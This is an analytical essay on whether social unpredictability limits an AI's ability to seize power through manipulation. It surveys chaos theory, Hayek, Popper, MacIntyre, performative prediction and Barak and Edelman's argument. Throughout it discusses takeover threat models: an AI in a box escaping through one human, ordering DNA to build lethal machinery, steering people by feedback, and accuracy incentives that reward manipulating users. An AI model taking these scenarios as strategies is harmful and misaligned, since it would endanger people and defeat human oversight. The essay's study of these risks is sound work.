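# Social Unpredictability as a Limit on Long-Range Manipulation by AI

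## The claim in dispute and the concepts behind it

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence have long argued about how a system far more intelligent than people might take power from them. Some hold that it could do so through a text conversation with one person, without weapons or robots, because a well-chosen message would lead that person, and then others, to carry out its plan. Critics answer that societies are too unpredictable for any intelligence to plan this sequence in advance, because what a listener does with a remark, and how an institution then reacts, depend on so many accidents. The answer helps determine whether developers can make a dangerous system safe by restricting what it can access.

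### The any-channel argument

The best-known statement of the first position comes from *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, will prove lethal. According to its second item, a sufficiently powerful mind, "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", would have little trouble reaching overwhelming capability without human infrastructure. Yudkowsky doesn't quantify "medium-bandwidth", but the channel in the example that follows is modest. The system gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who the client is to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds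 the machinery that kills people. Nearly all the difficulty is in the biochemistry. The plan needs very few human reactions, since the firm only has to fill a routine order and one person has to do a small odd job.

Other items in the list make broader claims about people. Yudkowsky counts as dangerous any system that is smart enough to treat humans as machinery it can manipulate and has a two-way channel to some of them. He thinks a much smarter system could probably get free just by producing outputs that humans look at. He argues by analogy that a thirteenth-century engineer who was shown the correct design of an air conditioner still would not see why cold air comes out, because the design exploits physical laws that nobody then knew. People understand their own minds about as poorly, Yudkowsky argues, and so should expect to lose to strategies they could not follow even while watching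 them. The analogy gives some reason to suspect that a single mind can be manipulated in ways nobody yet knows, but it is much weaker evidence about how far anyone could trace the effects of that manipulation through a long chain of other people.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later gave a version that depends less on persuasion. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a system that may talk to only one person, Alice, through whom its makers hope to get miraculous new technology. Alice must then carry out many steps that she does not understand, and at that point the system can act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that readers mistake this for the claim that a clever enough AI could persuade even the most suspicious gatekeeper, though they believe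 that too. (Yudkowsky once played the AI in a private chat and talked the other player into letting it out, with $20 of that player's money at stake and none of his own.) Their main point is that a system must influence the world to be useful, and that enough influence to be useful is also enough to do harm.

The term "any-channel argument" refers here to the general claim that a sufficiently capable AI could gain power through any output its makers allow it, even text alone.

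### One remark and a long chain

People also tell a more extreme story, which *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, describes in order to attack. In this story, an AI confined to a box says something that leads you to take a slightly different tone with the next person you meet. That sets off a series of events that no human could follow, ending in factories for molecular machines that could kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson think the idea is ridiculous because, somewhere along the chain, one thing will interact with another whose future no intelligence could predict.

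They also concede that they know the story only as oral tradition, having never found it in writing, and that few people would change their minds about AI risk if they gave it up. The DNA order and Alice do not depend on the story. The story is useful because it isolates one question, removing the biochemistry and the willing customer and leaving only the chain of human reactions.

Applied to human affairs at large, the objection is that institutions magnify small accidents and depend on the order in which those accidents occur, so the error in any forecast of a long chain of reactions soon grows too large for the forecast to be useful. Anyone who picks a first move for its effect many reactions later is therefore gambling, however intelligent they are.

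The reply is that a capable system could plan without foreseeing the whole chain of events, because it could observe the effect of each move and choose the next one accordingly. It would need to forecast only as far as its next chance to correct course.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued along these lines under Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a post on the same side, grants that chaos limits what such a system could do but denies that these limits would stop it from outwitting humanity. Judging between the two positions requires a fairly exact idea of what chaos makes impossible.

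### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Physicists use the word more narrowly than everyone else. Chaos is the property of a system in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Take two copies of the same system that start a very small distance δ apart. After a time t the gap between them is roughly δ multiplied by e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which small differences grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which the gap grows by a factor of about 2.7. (The graduate textbook ChaosBook gives that name to the whole horizon that follows, so the usage varies.)

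Now let Δ be the largest error a forecaster can tolerate. Set the growing gap equal to Δ, solve for the time, and the result is

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is about as large as the ordinary spread of outcomes, T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If a forecaster measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely, δ shrinks to δ/1000 and the logarithm grows by ln 1000, or about 6.9. The horizon therefore moves out by about 6.9 Lyapunov times, however precise the original measurement was. To double the horizon, a forecaster who has measured to one part in a million must measure to one part in a trillion. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, conclude that intelligence has diminishing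 returns in a chaotic system, since a more powerful mind would use most of its power to reduce errors in measuring the starting state.

Pinball shows how short the horizon can be. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) simplifies the table to three round disks of radius R at the corners of a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two, and a frictionless ball that bounces perfectly. If the ball's path is aimed to pass a distance b from a disk's centre, it strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db away, strikes at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Each ball leaves the disk at the angle at which it arrived, so the directions of the two outgoing paths differ by 2dθ. By the time the balls have crossed the gap, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this new error is at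 least 2L/R times the original error, db.

With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the error grows by a factor of 5 at each bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk dead centre, the other misses it. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would give a horizon of about 3 bounces. Making the launcher a thousand times more accurate would extend the horizon to between 7 and 8 bounces. A further thousandfold improvement, to atomic precision, would give the 12 bounces in Heninger's calculation.

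Heninger treats the size of an atom as a limit on precision that no technology could overcome, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a thing can have both a position and a velocity. This overstates the principle, which would permit an error nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram steel ball and so put the horizon at about 22 bounces. The mistake is nearly harmless because ten million times the precision adds only ten bounces, and the example is useful for showing how little such gains extend the horizon.

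In some systems, even this formula overestimates how far ahead we can predict, because it assumes that every thousandfold improvement adds the same extra time as the last. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) recounts why the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came to think in 1969 that the atmosphere is such a system. Errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Consider a computer model that has perfect observations and gives good forecasts for seven days, and whose only fault is that it treats each box of air in its grid as uniform. Halving the size of the boxes would capture finer detail, but errors in that detail grow, say, twice as fast, so the gain would be three and a half days. Halving them again would add a day and three quarters.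 The sum 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ... never passes 14 days, however small the boxes are.

Societies can be described in the same way, with passing moods inside conversations inside organisations, each changing at its own pace. But when people in this dispute call institutions chaotic, they are mostly drawing an analogy, and its worth depends on evidence about how institutions behave. ChaosBook warns that the exact definition of chaos is useless in practice for systems found in nature, because measuring a Lyapunov exponent properly would take endless observation. AI Impacts likewise concedes that systems with many variables often seem unpredictable without anyone being able to prove them chaotic. For a parliament or a labour market, there is no agreed value of λ to put into the formula.

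### Randomness, complexity and path dependence

Three other ideas are often called chaos, and randomness is the easiest to confuse with it. Early in the eighteenth century, Leibniz used colliding spheres to illustrate the belief that someone with enough insight could see the future in the present as in a mirror. ChaosBook uses nearly the same system to explain why this fails. The spheres obey exact laws, and an identical start always gives an identical path, but nobody can specify a start to infinite precision. In radioactive decay, by contrast, the starting conditions only partly determine the future, and a better measurement would not help. Chaos and randomness are harder to separate in real systems, because chaos amplifies thermal and quantum noise to everyday scale. The distinction still matters to an argument about intelligence, because extra insight improves prediction of a chaotic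 system slightly, at the logarithmic rate, but does not improve prediction of pure noise.

Complexity is different from chaos. A ball bouncing among three disks is a very simple system, but it is chaotic. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet its pressure follows a law that schoolchildren learn. So the fact that governments and markets have many parts does not show that they are chaotic. Growth of small differences, which a positive Lyapunov exponent indicates, is not enough either. A chaotic system also needs mixing, the physicists' term for paths folding back among one another. With only two disks, neighbouring paths would separate and never meet again. A third disk keeps sending them back among one another, so the number of possible routes doubles at each bounce and reaches 4,096 after twelve.

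A process is path dependent when its final outcome depends on the order of early, often accidental, events. The standard illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level nobody could have predicted, because the first few draws affect it so much. By the thousandth draw, one more ball hardly changes the share. In a chaotic system, by contrast, a small change matters as much late on as at the start.

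Chaos and path dependence have different implications for a would-be manipulator, though critics of long-range manipulation often cite them together as though each reinforced the other. Someone who pushes a chaotic system changes its future but cannot predict how. In a path-dependent process such as the urn model, someone who adds several red balls early can predict the result fairly well, and better with every draw.

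### Particular events and averages

Chaos prevents long-range prediction of particular events, but general patterns can still be predicted. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess from local climate records. We can't use those records to predict the exact temperature in Chicago at noon on a given day next January, but we can predict that it will probably be colder than in July. Palmer describes how forecasters work between these extremes. They run a model about fifty times from slightly different starting points and use the spread of the results to judge how predictable the atmosphere is that week. Relief agencies now act effectively without knowing whether a storm will come, by sending supplies once its probability passes a threshold they set in advance.

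Averages can be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems whose statistics drift unpredictably, and others that settle into one of several different patterns depending on how they began. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle. Even so, the stories about AI differ sharply in whether they depend on particular events or on averages. The story of the single remark depends on how one listener's tone changes and exactly how the next person responds. Yudkowsky's DNA order requires only that some of the many firms that make proteins, and some of the many people who would mix them for money, say yes. A system that sent one appeal to a million people would depend on the share who respond, and could be wrong about every individual.

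### Fixed plans and adaptive strategies

A fixed plan, which engineers call open-loop control, is a sequence of actions chosen in advance and not revised. An adaptive strategy, which engineers call closed-loop or feedback control, is a rule that picks each action after observing the result of the previous one.

A driver who plans every turn of the steering wheel before leaving home, then follows the plan blindfolded, will end up in a ditch within a minute because of a gust of wind or a slightly soft tyre. A more careful plan would only get the car a little further. A driver who watches the road can cross a continent without predicting any of the small corrections along the way. Predicting them would be impossible, but it is also unnecessary, because each correction depends only on the next few seconds of road.

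Feedback can steer a chaotic system only while the controller keeps observing and intervening. One commenter makes this point in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, saying that the system stops doing what the controller wanted once contact is lost. AI Impacts similarly allows that people might partly control the weather if they adjusted their inputs daily.

In the story of the single remark, the system follows a fixed plan with only one action. Once it has spoken, it never hears the altered tone or learns how the next person took the remark. Yudkowsky's two-way channel and the case of Alice differ because the system gets feedback. Alice comes back with results and further questions, so the system can adapt to what it can see. But from a conversation with one person, the system learns only what that person notices and chooses to report, and it may learn late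 or never what happens two or three people further on.

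## Why philosophers and economists have held that society cannot be foretold

The claim that nobody can plan a long chain of human reactions is older than chaos theory. Its best-known defenders wrote between the 1920s and the 1980s, mostly against governments, managers and Marxists who thought they could foresee or direct a society's future. They argued from how knowledge grows, how widely it is scattered, and how people react to forecasts about themselves. Few relied on the exponential growth of small errors. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have since applied similar reasoning to AI, but the older writers had human planners in mind, so for each of their arguments we should ask whether a far more capable mind would escape it.

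### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he admitted that his earlier papers had only shown historicism to be a poor method, but claimed that he had now refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history.

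An essay in Mises Wire that tests the argument treats the second premise as the key step. Popper defends this premise by arguing that we cannot know today what we will only discover tomorrow, since anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it. He held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance, and that the same is true of a society of predictors working together.

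So the argument applies to any intelligence, but only to what that intelligence has yet to learn. An AI well ahead of human researchers could foresee the content of many of their discoveries, though perhaps not who would make them or when. But it could not foresee its own discoveries or those of equally capable rival systems.

Popper's conclusion also goes further than his premises allow. Knowledge influences history but doesn't determine all of it, and Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. The Mises Wire essay mentions a related objection, that Marx described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. Popper's argument is much stronger against a plan that takes decades than against a plan to bribe an official this week, because the briber doesn't need to forecast how science will develop.

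### Knowledge scattered among millions of people

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the facts needed to plan a whole economy are never "given" to a single mind that could work out what follows from them. They are spread among people like the shipper who knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and much of this knowledge is soon out of date. Markets work without anyone collecting it, because when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it without needing to know why.

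In a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, Hayek argued that a good theory of a complex system lets us predict the general pattern of events but not the particular ones, which depend on more facts than anyone can gather. He later illustrated the point with a ball game between evenly matched players. If we knew how attentive each player was at every moment, and the state of their hearts, lungs and muscles, we could probably predict the result. We can't find these things out, so we can predict what sort of game it will be but not who will win.

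This obstacle depends heavily on the planner's abilities. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that powerful AI would weaken it in two ways, by writing down local knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and by processing far more data than any office could. The economist Acemoglu (2023) suggests that AI may have changed the problem even if Hayek was right about the merits of decentralisation. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies that such optimists ignore the differences between kinds of knowledge and treat every unsolved problem as an engineering detail. Some of the facts a planner needs may not exist yet. For example, a buyer may not form a preference about what to give up for a larger flat until she has to choose, so no sensor could collect it earlier.

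In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) applies Hayek's argument to AI. He thinks neither an AI nor a human could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to inadequate data rather than randomness, because too many factors matter and people influence one another. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes his other examples, which include a contest to predict family outcomes from unusually rich data and the question of whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on the weather that morning. Sunstein concludes that the debate about AI is the same as the old one about socialist planning.

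But a limit that comes from missing data weakens as the data improve. Sunstein concedes that an AI might predict even these things if it could "know everything about everything". He also allows that a powerful system might give an accurate range of probabilities and that the range might narrow over time, though for some problems he doubts it would narrow much. Someone appealing to a million people needs only probabilities. And someone who wants one official's signature needs to know much less than Hayek's planner, who has to coordinate a whole economy.

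### Why purposes miscarry

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate action so often has results that nobody foresaw. People may lack the knowledge they need, or wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore other effects, or act on values that forbid them to weigh consequences. These causes would not necessarily limit a very capable AI system, because ignorance and error shrink with ability and the other two causes depend on motive.

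Merton added that people respond to predictions, a cause of unpredictability that intelligence alone does not remove. Marx predicted that the working class would grow more miserable. Socialists spread the message, workers organised, and collective bargaining slowed the process he had predicted.

In *After Virtue* (1981), the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had a narrower target, the manager who claims authority over other people on the grounds that he knows how to steer them. MacIntyre argued that to steer people reliably, a manager would need law-like generalisations, which state that if he brings about an event of one kind, an event of another kind will follow. Social scientists have never supplied them. They accept counterexamples to their generalisations and can't say exactly where those generalisations stop applying. MacIntyre traced this failure to four permanent sources of unpredictability.

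- **Invention.** Nobody could have predicted the wheel, an example that The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* repeats, because to describe it in advance would have been to invent it. This is close to Popper's argument and has the same limits.
- **Undecided choices.** I can't predict a decision that I have not yet made. An observer might predict it for me, but if he means to intervene in my life he has undecided choices of his own, and since those will affect me he can't fully predict me either. MacIntyre exempts God, because an omniscient being never faces an unmade decision.
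- **The game-like character of social life.** Each player tries to guess what the others will do while misleading them about his own plans. People also play several games at once, with no fixed list of players or rules. MacIntyre jokes that in real life, the reply to a chess move may be a lob over the net.
- **Pure accident.** William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill.

The point about undecided choices is most awkward for a manipulator, who intends to intervene. A manipulator can partly avoid the problem by deciding in advance what it will do in each situation. But it would still have to work out how people would respond in each one, and the number of situations multiplies with every step.

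MacIntyre also conceded that much of social life is predictable. People keep to timetables, as they must to coordinate with others. Some statistical regularities hold even when nobody can explain them. Laws of nature constrain everyone, as do lasting social conditions such as the link between children's class and their schooling. Dallas Baptist University's outline of *After Virtue* adds that he thought people would always make errors in prediction, but perhaps not equally, which would allow some forecasters to be much better than others.

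MacIntyre concludes that managers lack the knowledge that their claim to steer people requires, and that the best of them are good actors. When a manager acts and the desired result follows, MacIntyre compares him to a clergyman who was lucky enough to pray for rain just before a drought ended. But he also holds that organisations succeed by being flexible and adaptable, which does not require law-like knowledge. His argument therefore counts heavily against a manager who promises a particular result by a particular route, but much less against one who watches what happens and adjusts.

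Before the book appeared, scholars already disagreed about how deep this unpredictability goes. In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that attempts to explain society scientifically must fail because society is not predictable in the way that science requires. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this because it would rule out any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's argument but thought that the trouble came from self-interpretation, because what people think they are doing is part of what the event is. If strikers come to see their strike as a revolution, it becomes a different event, and a forecaster would have to foresee the change in their ideas as well as their movements. That is hard, but nobody has proved it impossible for a better mind. *Comments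 on MacIntyre* (2013), a response to one of his talks, observes that the messiness he describes doesn't depend on anything uncaused and is closer to Hayek's complexity.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the forecast that changes its subject

A reflexive prediction is one that changes the outcome it describes once people hear it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made the problem famous in 1928 with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes leaves London on the Dover train with Professor Moriarty in pursuit. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off early, at Canterbury, and escapes. Morgenstern pointed out that a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury. But a cleverer Holmes would have foreseen that too and stayed on to Dover, and this chain of reasoning only gets longer, without end, as both men become more intelligent.

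Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later found a solution, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, 0 if he goes to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, and −50 if he stops at Canterbury while Holmes reaches Dover and escapes to the Continent. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability q, Moriarty averages 100q points by going to Dover and 100(1 − q) − 50q by stopping at Canterbury. Both averages equal 40 when q = 2/5. So if Holmes chooses at random, with a 2/5 chance of going to Dover, Moriarty can't average more than 40 however clever he is.

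This limit holds for any intelligence, but it protects only people who know they are in a contest and are willing to act at random. Most people who ask for advice meet neither condition.

Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that it is impossible to predict the behavior of someone who is determined to defy the prediction and has all the predictor's data and theories. That person can work out the prediction without being told it, then do the opposite. The philosophers David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that this assumes both sides have time to finish their calculations. The strategy fails against a predictor who thinks far faster than the person does, so Scriven's argument offers little protection to humans facing a much more capable machine.

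Morgenstern was more worried about economics. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount his view that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would invalidate itself by causing activity that changed the outcome. In a modern example, a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, and drivers then fill it. Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. When a site predicts that you will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes you more likely to watch it.

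### Why some public forecast can still come true

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow. Suppose a forecaster announces that a share p of people will do something, and a share R(p) do it after hearing the announcement. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p.

The forecast p and the result R(p) both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least zero when the forecaster announces 0 and at most zero when the forecaster announces 1. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the result jump, then the difference must be zero at some value of p from 0 to 1, and the forecast is true at that value.

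Suppose, for example, that a pollster announces that a share p of voters will support a measure, and after hearing this, a share 0.3 + 0.5p support it. Announcements of 0.4 and 0.8 are both wrong, because they lead to support of 0.5 and 0.7. An announcement of 0.6 is correct, because p = 0.6 solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p. If similar votes take place regularly, the pollster can find this value without knowing the formula by announcing the previous result each time. Starting from 0.4, the next announcements are 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, and the distance from 0.6 keeps halving.

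The theorem guarantees that a self-confirming forecast exists, but a forecaster who has only one chance must still find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that finding it requires knowing R, including how far people will believe the announcement, so a true forecast may exist that no forecaster discovers. Past records may not be enough to work out R either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a published prediction as an intervention that affects the outcome. For example, the property site Zillow's estimate of a house's value influences its sale price. If the estimates always followed smoothly from the facts about each house, past sales records may not be enough to separate the effect of the estimate from the effect of the facts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that randomising some of the predictions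 can solve this, but the forecaster then has to experiment on people.

A public forecast may also have no correct value if people's response to it is discontinuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example in which announcing a probability p makes the event's actual probability p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single announcement is right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average. Perdomo proves that, however people respond, a forecaster who learns from their responses and may randomise can find calibrated forecasts, which roughly means that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

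That is a strong answer to Morgenstern, but calibration is a modest standard. Using a different model, of an economy with many interacting markets under uncertainty, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Choosing which forecast comes true

The equation R(p) = p can have several solutions. Suppose a bank's depositors copy one another, and the share who withdraw their money is 3p² − 2p³ when a forecaster announces p. The self-confirming forecasts are then 0, 0.5 and 1. If everyone believes the forecaster, an announcement that nobody will withdraw comes true, and so does an announcement that everybody will. The forecaster can therefore decide whether the bank fails and be right either way, so checking the forecast's accuracy would not reveal that the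 forecaster had a choice. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable, because an announcement of 0.51 produces a share of about 0.515, and announcing each result as the next forecast would keep raising the share.

Palacio-Vera reaches a similar result in a model that contains what he calls trackers, who do what they expect others to do, and hermits, who do the opposite. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not. The obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. The sociologist Richard Henshel described how a forecast that comes true can raise the forecaster's standing, which makes the next forecast more likely to come true. *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* calls this a prestige loop. For an AI that many people trust, the unpredictability of a crowd left to itself may therefore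 be less of a barrier than it appears. But full belief is hard to achieve, and a central bank might end it just by contradicting the forecaster.

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2020, when Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the pattern of behaviour that results once people respond to a model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on behaviour with pattern D. The performative risk of θ is its error on the behaviour that it causes itself, Risk(θ, D(θ)). If people are currently responding to an older model φ, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split this into two parts:

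Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error in predicting how people behave now, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The term in square brackets is the change in error that comes from changing how people behave, and reducing it is steering.

In Perdomo's example, a forecaster can greatly reduce its error by steering the outcome. The calibrated forecaster, whose predictions stay near 0.5, has an average squared error of about 0.25, which is no better than predicting 50% for a coin toss. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the event happens only 1% of the time and the error falls to 0.01. Announcing 1 works just as well. Rewarding a system only for accuracy would thus give it an incentive to push people towards whichever behaviour is easiest to predict, even if nobody intended it to manipulate them.

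How far an AI could push people depends on its market position. Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure called performative power, which is the furthest that a firm could, by changing its predictions or rankings, move its users on average from what they would otherwise have done. Under suitable conditions, this limits how much the firm can gain by steering them. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, and personalised predictions increase it. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any. By that reasoning, an AI adviser that people could easily replace would have much less influence than one they all relied on, provided that the alternatives didn't push them in the same direction.

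Performative power measures how far people move, regardless of direction. A platform that scattered its users unpredictably could score as high as one that moved them all to the same place, so a high score does not show that the platform can predict where its users will end up after several reactions.

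## The argument that AI would gain little from long-range planning

Since 2020, researchers writing about AI have argued for a more modest version of the old doubt about planners. They accept that a machine might forecast and plan better than any human, but they expect the extra intelligence to make little difference over long horizons, because far enough ahead even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. If they are right, an AI seeking power would have no decisive advantage in the kind of planning that the story of the single remark requires.

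Barak and Edelman set out the fullest version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. They accept for the sake of argument that a system far better than people in many fields will one day exist, and deny only that it would end up in charge.

### Engineers and chief executives

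Barak and Edelman divide goals by how soon someone can judge the result. For them, designing a bridge is a short-term goal, because others can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a firm's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the firm has tried it. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal, which might involve founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

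On their account, people would lose control only if some powerful AI had long-term goals and if such AIs were so useful in several key fields that anyone who relied on short-term AI would fall badly behind. They doubt that long-term AI would be so much more useful. People facing a hostile AI would have AI engineers, security tools and advisers of their own, so comparing the AI with unaided humans is misleading. The relevant comparison is between a firm with a human chief executive and AI staff, and a firm run entirely by AI.

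In Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its advice in terms that people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation. The strategy is like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which works because the program has a good answer to each possible reply, and so on through an enormous tree of moves. It pays off only if the firm keeps following it, so the humans would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable for elaborate trees of moves and countermoves to be much use.

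Barak and Edelman's argument depends on the adviser being harmless. Like the system in Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Alice, the adviser talks while a human acts. Barak and Edelman would make it safe by giving it only short-term goals and having people check its reasons, which is usually easier than finding the answer themselves. If the adviser secretly had long-term goals, or if people stopped checking, the human chief executive would offer little protection.

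They also concede that AI would have the skills that Yudkowsky's DNA order needs, which are mostly technical. They rely on people having equally good tools to defend against such an attack, such as software proved secure, and the unpredictability of society does not help much. They discuss persuasion in only a few lines and are sceptical of it because, they argue, intelligence helps so little in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But people are much better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, usually because they offer it something it wants more.

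A reader commented on Barak and Edelman's essay that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so they would have to rule out every such strategy. This is a fair criticism of the title, but the essay itself claims only that the advantage will probably be small.

### How much skill a long horizon rewards

The argument centres on a curve, which Barak and Edelman call a cartoon, showing how much skill a forecaster needs to predict events about as well as anyone could, depending on how far off the events are. The required skill rises at first, because events further off depend on more things. Past the prediction horizon, a simple baseline predicts as well as any other method, and the required skill falls back to a modest level. A very capable forecaster therefore has a large advantage at middle distances and almost none beyond them. The psychologist Philip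 Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions on which no amount of effort helps.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, gives another example of how little extra precision helps. For an object whose motion follows a simple chaotic rule, a measurement a million times more precise extends the forecast only from 49 seconds to 74. The paper concludes that for any mind, accurate forecasts of human events more than minutes, hours or days ahead may be impossible. This goes much too far, since a rule with one variable is weak evidence about human events, and some of these, such as the yearly filing of tax returns, can be forecast reliably much further ahead.

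The same paper also gives a reason to think small advantages matter. A chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. A trader who can see five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate a market. So greater intelligence may extend the forecast horizon only a little but still greatly improve the chance of winning, particularly in a contest with many rounds.

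AI Impacts accepts part of the curve but thinks it has the wrong shape. When a system is chaotic, each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit, but the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them is difficult. Years are also a poor measure of the horizon, because systems differ so much in how fast errors grow. The slow movement of rock in the earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, whereas a pinball player can't predict the ball's path beyond a few bounces.

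### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman draw evidence about human careers from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests. The table shows the average cognitive score for each occupation and how many standard deviations it is above the average for all men. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, and about 0.1% are more than three.

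| Occupation | Score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

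Leaders score lower than doctors, although the chief executives of the largest firms earned about three times as much (1.93 million kronor a year against 640,000). Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on the ability to process information, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. They find it implausible that firms paying so much are all failing to hire cleverer people who would do better.

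Selection weakens this inference. If a job needs several qualities, the people who get it will be fairly good at all of them but seldom exceptional at any one, even when more of each would always help. Suppose that nine independent qualities, including intelligence, matter equally, and that firms choose people whose total is three standard deviations above average. Those people's intelligence will typically be only one standard deviation above average, which is close to the Swedish figures. Someone who was average in the other eight qualities could match their total by being nine standard deviations above average in intelligence. No human is that intelligent, but a machine might be. More generally, AI Impacts notes that any trade-off between intelligence and a quality such as charisma would explain the Swedish data.

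The table also contains some evidence against the argument. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-range if it involves more people as well as more time, so by their definition the chief executives with the longest horizons are the cleverest. All nine groups score within one standard deviation of each other, so the data provide very little evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

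### Training for distant rewards

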